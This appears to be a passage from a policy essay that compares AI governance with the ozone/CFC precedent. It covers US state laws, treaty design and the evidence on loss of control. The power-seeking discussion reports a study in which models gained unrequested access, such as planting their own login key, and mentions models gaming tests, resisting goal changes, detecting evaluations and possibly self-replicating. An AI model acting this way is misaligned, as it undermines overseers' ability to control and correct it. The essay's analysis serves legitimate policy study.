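American states have mostly chosen rules that produce information. The table sorts the main laws and one federal bill by how much they require of a developer before anything has gone wrong.

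| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement before harm | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework | Report within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Independent audit every year, from 2028 | Rules similar to California's and New York's |
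| Federal MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before releasing an advanced model | No approval needed for states to keep stricter rules |

California's and New York's laws make it harder for a developer to release a dangerous model quietly, but they do not forbid releasing a model just because it is dangerous. California's law also protects whistleblowers, so it covers several of the goals that Casper and colleagues had marked as missing in the United States. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

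Another weakness of deadlines for reporting incidents is that a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic took months to find one in its own records. A short deadline is therefore useful only if companies must also search for incidents.

Illinois goes further. In July 2026 it became the first state to adopt a law requiring annual outside audits of large AI developers. The auditors will face the same problems as METR, including limited access, secret evidence and a shortage of agreed methods. The legal requirement may solve the access problem, but it will not produce agreed methods.

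Congress has not settled on an approach. The FRONTIER Act, one of several pending bills, would create a federal regulator but sets no binding safety standards. In October a draft bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Because the draft would have overridden so much state law, Mowshowitz doubts that it would be better than no bill. A weak federal law could also reduce the information available by removing the state rules that now produce reports.

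Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only rule in the table that would reverse the burden of proof. The other three let a developer release a model unless someone finds a reason to stop it. Under this bill, the developer would have to wait for permission, and the government would have to decide what evidence was enough to grant it. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, no developer could yet prove that a highly capable model was safe, so the regulator would have to refuse such models or approve them on its own judgment.

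## Where the comparison between CFCs and AI holds and where it fails

People who want early limits on AI often cite the ozone treaty as a precedent. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to put advanced AI under an international body, says that scientists discovered CFCs were making a hole in the ozone layer and governments then agreed to phase them out. That account omits the eleven years between the theory and the discovery of the hole, the period most like the present dispute over AI. CFCs and AI are alike in some respects and very different in others, so they have to be compared feature by feature.

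| Feature | CFCs | Advanced AI | Favors for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Measured reaction rates, a predicted quantity | No agreed equation, some testable predictions | Later action |
| Lag | Decades, because of physics | Shorter, and dependent on people | Earlier action |
| Reversibility | Slow natural recovery | Possibly none after a loss of control | Earlier action |
| Detection | No small-scale test of the whole system | Many tests, of doubtful relevance to later systems | A short wait at most |
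| Producers | A few chemical companies | A few developers, for now | Earlier action |
| Substitutes | Easy for sprays, slow for other uses | None for the most capable systems | Later or narrower limits |
| Verification | Countable, and visible in the air | Chips are countable, methods are not | Early monitoring, a later treaty |
| Incentives | DuPont could profit from limits | Developers might gain if limits bind their rivals | Unclear |

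### Theory and tests

The main theoretical reason to expect a loss of control is instrumental convergence. Whatever an AI agent's goal is, it will usually do better with more resources and worse if somebody switches it off. A sufficiently capable agent might therefore seek power even if nobody asked it to. Nobody can use this idea to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, whereas chemists could calculate ozone loss from reaction rates.

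Philosophers also disagree about how much it proves. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for an existential risk needs a strong version of the claim, which neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the claim but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often unclear which option gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining near-total power. If Tarsney is right, the theory is least informative about the systems that researchers can safely test.

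Researchers can still test whether existing models seek power. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven leading models on 2,800 tasks that involved running a Linux computer, and looked for actions that gained a model more access or influence than the task required. For example, a model asked to secure remote logins might also add its own key so that it could get back in later. In some runs, the researchers threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. After they corrected for errors by the AI judges, the rate of power-seeking was between zero and about 5 percent, depending on the model. The judges detected power-seeking every time the researchers told models to seek power, so the low rates are not simply the result of judges being unable to recognize it.

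This is fairly good evidence that current models do not usually seek power by default, but much weaker evidence about more capable models. The researchers also found that gaming the tests and resisting changes of goal were bigger problems. Still, the balloon samples of 1975 matched what the CFC theory predicted, and the theory of AI power-seeking has had no comparable success. That favors cheaper or later measures on AI than the same level of concern would have justified for CFCs.

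AI researchers have one great advantage over atmospheric chemists, who could not build a second stratosphere to experiment on. Anyone with access to a model can run it thousands of times on an isolated computer. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of this general kind. They rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole ability in question, and would carry over to real use. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", their term for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored well on carrying over to real use.

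For the most dangerous abilities, that weakness may be permanent. The most realistic test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet and keep running there is to let it try, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues therefore want regulators to expect less mature evidence for loss of control than for simpler risks. This is reasonable up to a point, but a regulator who lowers the standard of evidence for every danger that is hard to test will have trouble rejecting claims about dangers that don't exist.

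Test results also go out of date quickly. The review covered models up to mid-2025, and on balance the evidence suggested that they did not understand their own situation. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reported that models can often detect when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues add that capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand, so even an agreed danger threshold might be hard to apply. Ozone research had a similar problem when a careful experiment tested the crucial surface reactions on acid instead of ice. The ability to run tests is a good reason to wait a few months for a particular result, but not to wait indefinitely.

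### Lag, speed and reversibility

No law of physics delays harm from AI, as it did with CFCs, but other things could have a similar effect.

The closest match to releasing CFCs is releasing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. Once published, weights can be copied indefinitely, so they never decay as a gas does, though they may matter less as defenses improve and newer models overtake them. Dependence on AI is more like the CFCs held in old refrigerators. If hospitals and banks organize their work around a few AI providers, a government that later finds a fault cannot simply turn the systems off. A Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, warns that a simultaneous failure at the major providers could disrupt banking, health care and food distribution. Competition makes each company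 reluctant to slow down alone, and legislatures take years to pass laws.

Speed is probably a larger problem than these lags. If a dangerous AI ability doubled every six months, it would grow sixteenfold over two years of negotiations, while CFC production growing at 5 percent a year would have risen by about 10 percent. Resources' *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence* draws a similar contrast with climate change, whose greatest risks are decades away, while some experts expect catastrophic risks from AI within several years. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* takes nearly the opposite lesson from climate change, recommending patiently building organizations and relationships because people will be dealing with the dangers of AI for years.

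AI's rapid development is a reason to regulate early, but it also means that a detailed rule may be obsolete before it takes effect. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, relates this to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Governments can easily change a technology's course early on, when they know little about its effects, but by the time they know more, changing it is hard. Nobody has a figure for AI like the 85 percent cut that would have stopped chlorine from accumulating.

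A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it, whereas nobody could retrieve CFCs from the stratosphere. Once a model's weights are published, though, nobody can withdraw them. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover this century, but people who lost control of a powerful AI system might never regain it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect a loss of control, points out that people usually learn how to govern a technology from experience with it in use, which is little help if the first serious failure is permanent.

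In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that this inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution against rare catastrophes than uncertainty is. The argument supports early limits on irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of an exceptionally capable model, more than it supports limits on AI in general. Wiener also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another.

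### Producers, substitutes and enforcement

The EPA had only five American CFC producers to watch. Chesterman notes that a small number of companies likewise decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, and when to release it. Having so few producers makes limits easier to administer and is a reason to adopt them before more appear. But making CFCs took a chemical plant, while copying a model's published weights costs almost nothing, so a government that waits may have many more people to regulate.

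AI's lack of a substitute points the other way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of possible dangers from AI, lists three conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed: scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and financial arrangements that made joining attractive to poorer countries. AI does not clearly meet any of them. Someone who gave up CFC hairspray could buy a pump bottle, but no other product does everything a general-purpose AI system can. Without such systems, people might miss out on benefits such as new medical treatments.

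How much people would give up under a limit on AI depends on what it restricts. A rule that applied only to training more powerful models would let people keep the systems they already use, much as the EPA's proposed freeze would have let existing CFC production continue. A closer counterpart to a CFC substitute would be a highly capable system that its developers could show to be safe. AI companies may invest too little in developing one until a rule requires it, as chemical companies did with CFC substitutes.

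Substitutes can bring new problems. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses, do not destroy ozone, but some of them warm the climate thousands of times as much per molecule as carbon dioxide. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), a blog post, says governments had to amend the Protocol in 2016 to reduce HFC use. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* describes HFCs only as safer. Similarly, a limit on computing power might push AI developers toward more efficient algorithms, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor.

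Limits on CFCs were easier to verify than limits on AI would be. Governments could count tons of gas, and atmospheric measurements provided an independent check. When emissions of CFC-11 rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists detected the increase in the air. Inspectors could count AI chips and large data centers, but not the ideas that make training more efficient. Wilkinson and colleagues also think that China cannot accept outside access to its models' weights and training, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home.

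The Protocol's trade restrictions worked partly because they covered a narrow class of goods. Advanced chips are a narrow class too, and a treaty could stop its members from selling them to countries that refused to join. Members would find it much harder to keep out AI services delivered over the internet or products designed with AI. The Protocol also rewarded members. Its fund had paid out over $4 billion by 2023 to help developing countries switch to substitutes, according to *Lessons from Ozone*. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recommends this mix of incentives and penalties as a model for dealing with cyber threats. For AI, the equivalent reward might be access to computing power or to well-tested models.

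These obstacles make a quick, binding treaty unlikely. They are also a reason to start early on developing ways to monitor chips and data centers, since governments will need that monitoring when they reach an agreement.

### Who could gain from limits

DuPont could profit from limits on CFCs, which were only one of its many products. AI is nearly the whole business of some leading developers, and they have no replacement to sell if a government restricts their most advanced models.

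AI companies might still gain from a slower race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that have to choose between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A limit that bound all of them could then leave each better off. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favored a slower pace, but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

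Established developers could also profit from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, so their support for a rule would be weak evidence that it makes anyone safer. Similarly, DuPont's support for a 50 percent cut did not show that it was the right one.

*Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on a personal website, is more pessimistic about cooperation. It describes a game in which a player who races gets 4 points if the other holds back and 2 if the other also races. A player who holds back gets 3 points if the other does too and 1 if the other races. Racing is therefore better whatever the other player does, and the essay argues that the prize for racing does not shrink over time, whereas it does in fisheries and climate. But both players do better if both hold back than if both race. So although the game is a good argument against relying on promises, it also shows why both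 sides might want a treaty that could detect and punish cheating.

### Warning events and treaties

Many people expect governments to limit AI only after a frightening event, as they limited CFCs after the discovery of the ozone hole. Chesterman thinks major changes in global institutions require a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

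Similar accidents have had different results, though. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to American reforms but no treaty, probably because it did little harm abroad. After Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, governments adopted two conventions within five months. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a nonbinding plan.

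Chernobyl and the ozone hole both threatened people across borders, and in each case an international body was ready to run the negotiations. Agreement on the cause seems to help but was not essential, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what caused the hole. Wilkinson and colleagues studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They concluded that a crisis can speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely creates new ones. They want governments to draft AI treaties before a crisis, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and decide what conditions would activate emergency powers.

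An AI accident might be a less effective warning than the ozone hole. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which supports halting development of more capable general AI, emphasizes how much present harms differ from those it warns about. If an AI system shut down a power grid, many people might conclude that the grid needed better security, not that future systems could escape human control.

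*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of two competitors to make a different objection. In the model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so learning that it would be worse than expected does not change either one's incentive to finish first. If each side trusts its own system more than its rival's, the warning may speed up the race. This result depends on the loser getting almost nothing. If the loser got more, fear of disaster would presumably have more effect. So far, the incidents of summer 2026 have not produced a treaty.

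### The danger of a single precedent

The Montreal Protocol is arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, so anyone who uses it as their only precedent will expect too much. Climate change is an equally natural comparison. Chesterman points out that governments have struggled to act on climate change despite a fairly clear scientific consensus, and that AI moves faster and has no such consensus. According to Finke, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had submitted their required emissions plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

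Arms control provides a larger sample. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, examined 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the regulated weapons had no oversight. The sample leaves out every treaty that negotiators failed to conclude, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it is.

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* rejects such comparisons, arguing that likening AI to nuclear weapons and climate change distorts the debate about regulation. Other writers combine several precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists proposals that draw on civil aviation, climate science, particle physics and financial standards, as well as arms control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects several overlapping institutions to emerge instead of one borrowed model. Using many precedents is better than using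 one, but only if the analysis includes failures as well as successes.

### Design features that transfer

The design of the Montreal Protocol is easier to copy for AI than the chemistry or politics behind it. Governments began with a partial cut in CFCs and expected to revise it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) attributes part of the Protocol's success to its clearly defined scope and proposes that the main track of future AI summits cover only the safety of advanced AI. A first AI agreement could similarly apply only to the largest training runs.

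Finke thinks AI develops too quickly for governments to research first and set limits later, as they did with ozone. Finke would first limit the computing power used in training, then settle the conditions for relaxing that limit. Governments could still keep the first step modest by setting the limit near the level developers already use.

An AI agreement could also use scheduled scientific reviews like the Protocol's, but they would need to be more frequent. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on climate assessments to recommend rules that are based on science and updated as it advances. The Protocol's members review their controls at least every four years. An AI capability that doubled every six months would grow 256-fold in that time, so an AI agreement would need reviews at least once a year.

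Some rules could tighten without a new negotiation. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, as Wilkinson and colleagues describe, regulators began to score the world's most important banks. A bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. AI regulators could use test results or incident reports as similar triggers. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to other fields that already have methods for reporting near misses and combining related incidents. Several minor escapes through the same software flaw, for example, might together count as a serious one.

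Conditions for loosening limits are much rarer. Finke examined arms control, climate and ozone agreements and found none that specified what achievement would end it. Yet skeptics have more reason to accept a limit if they know what evidence would lift it. The FDA promised roughly this when it banned CFC sprays. A period without accidents would be a poor condition, because it might only mean the limits were working. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident on purpose. A panel of experts could judge whether safety methods had improved enough, but governments might refuse to accept its decision.

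Finke proposes that the limits last five years while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing them. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or end the agreement. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. The expiry date would protect skeptics from permanent limits, but a company that expected the members to deadlock could stockpile chips and start a much larger training run as soon as the limits ended.
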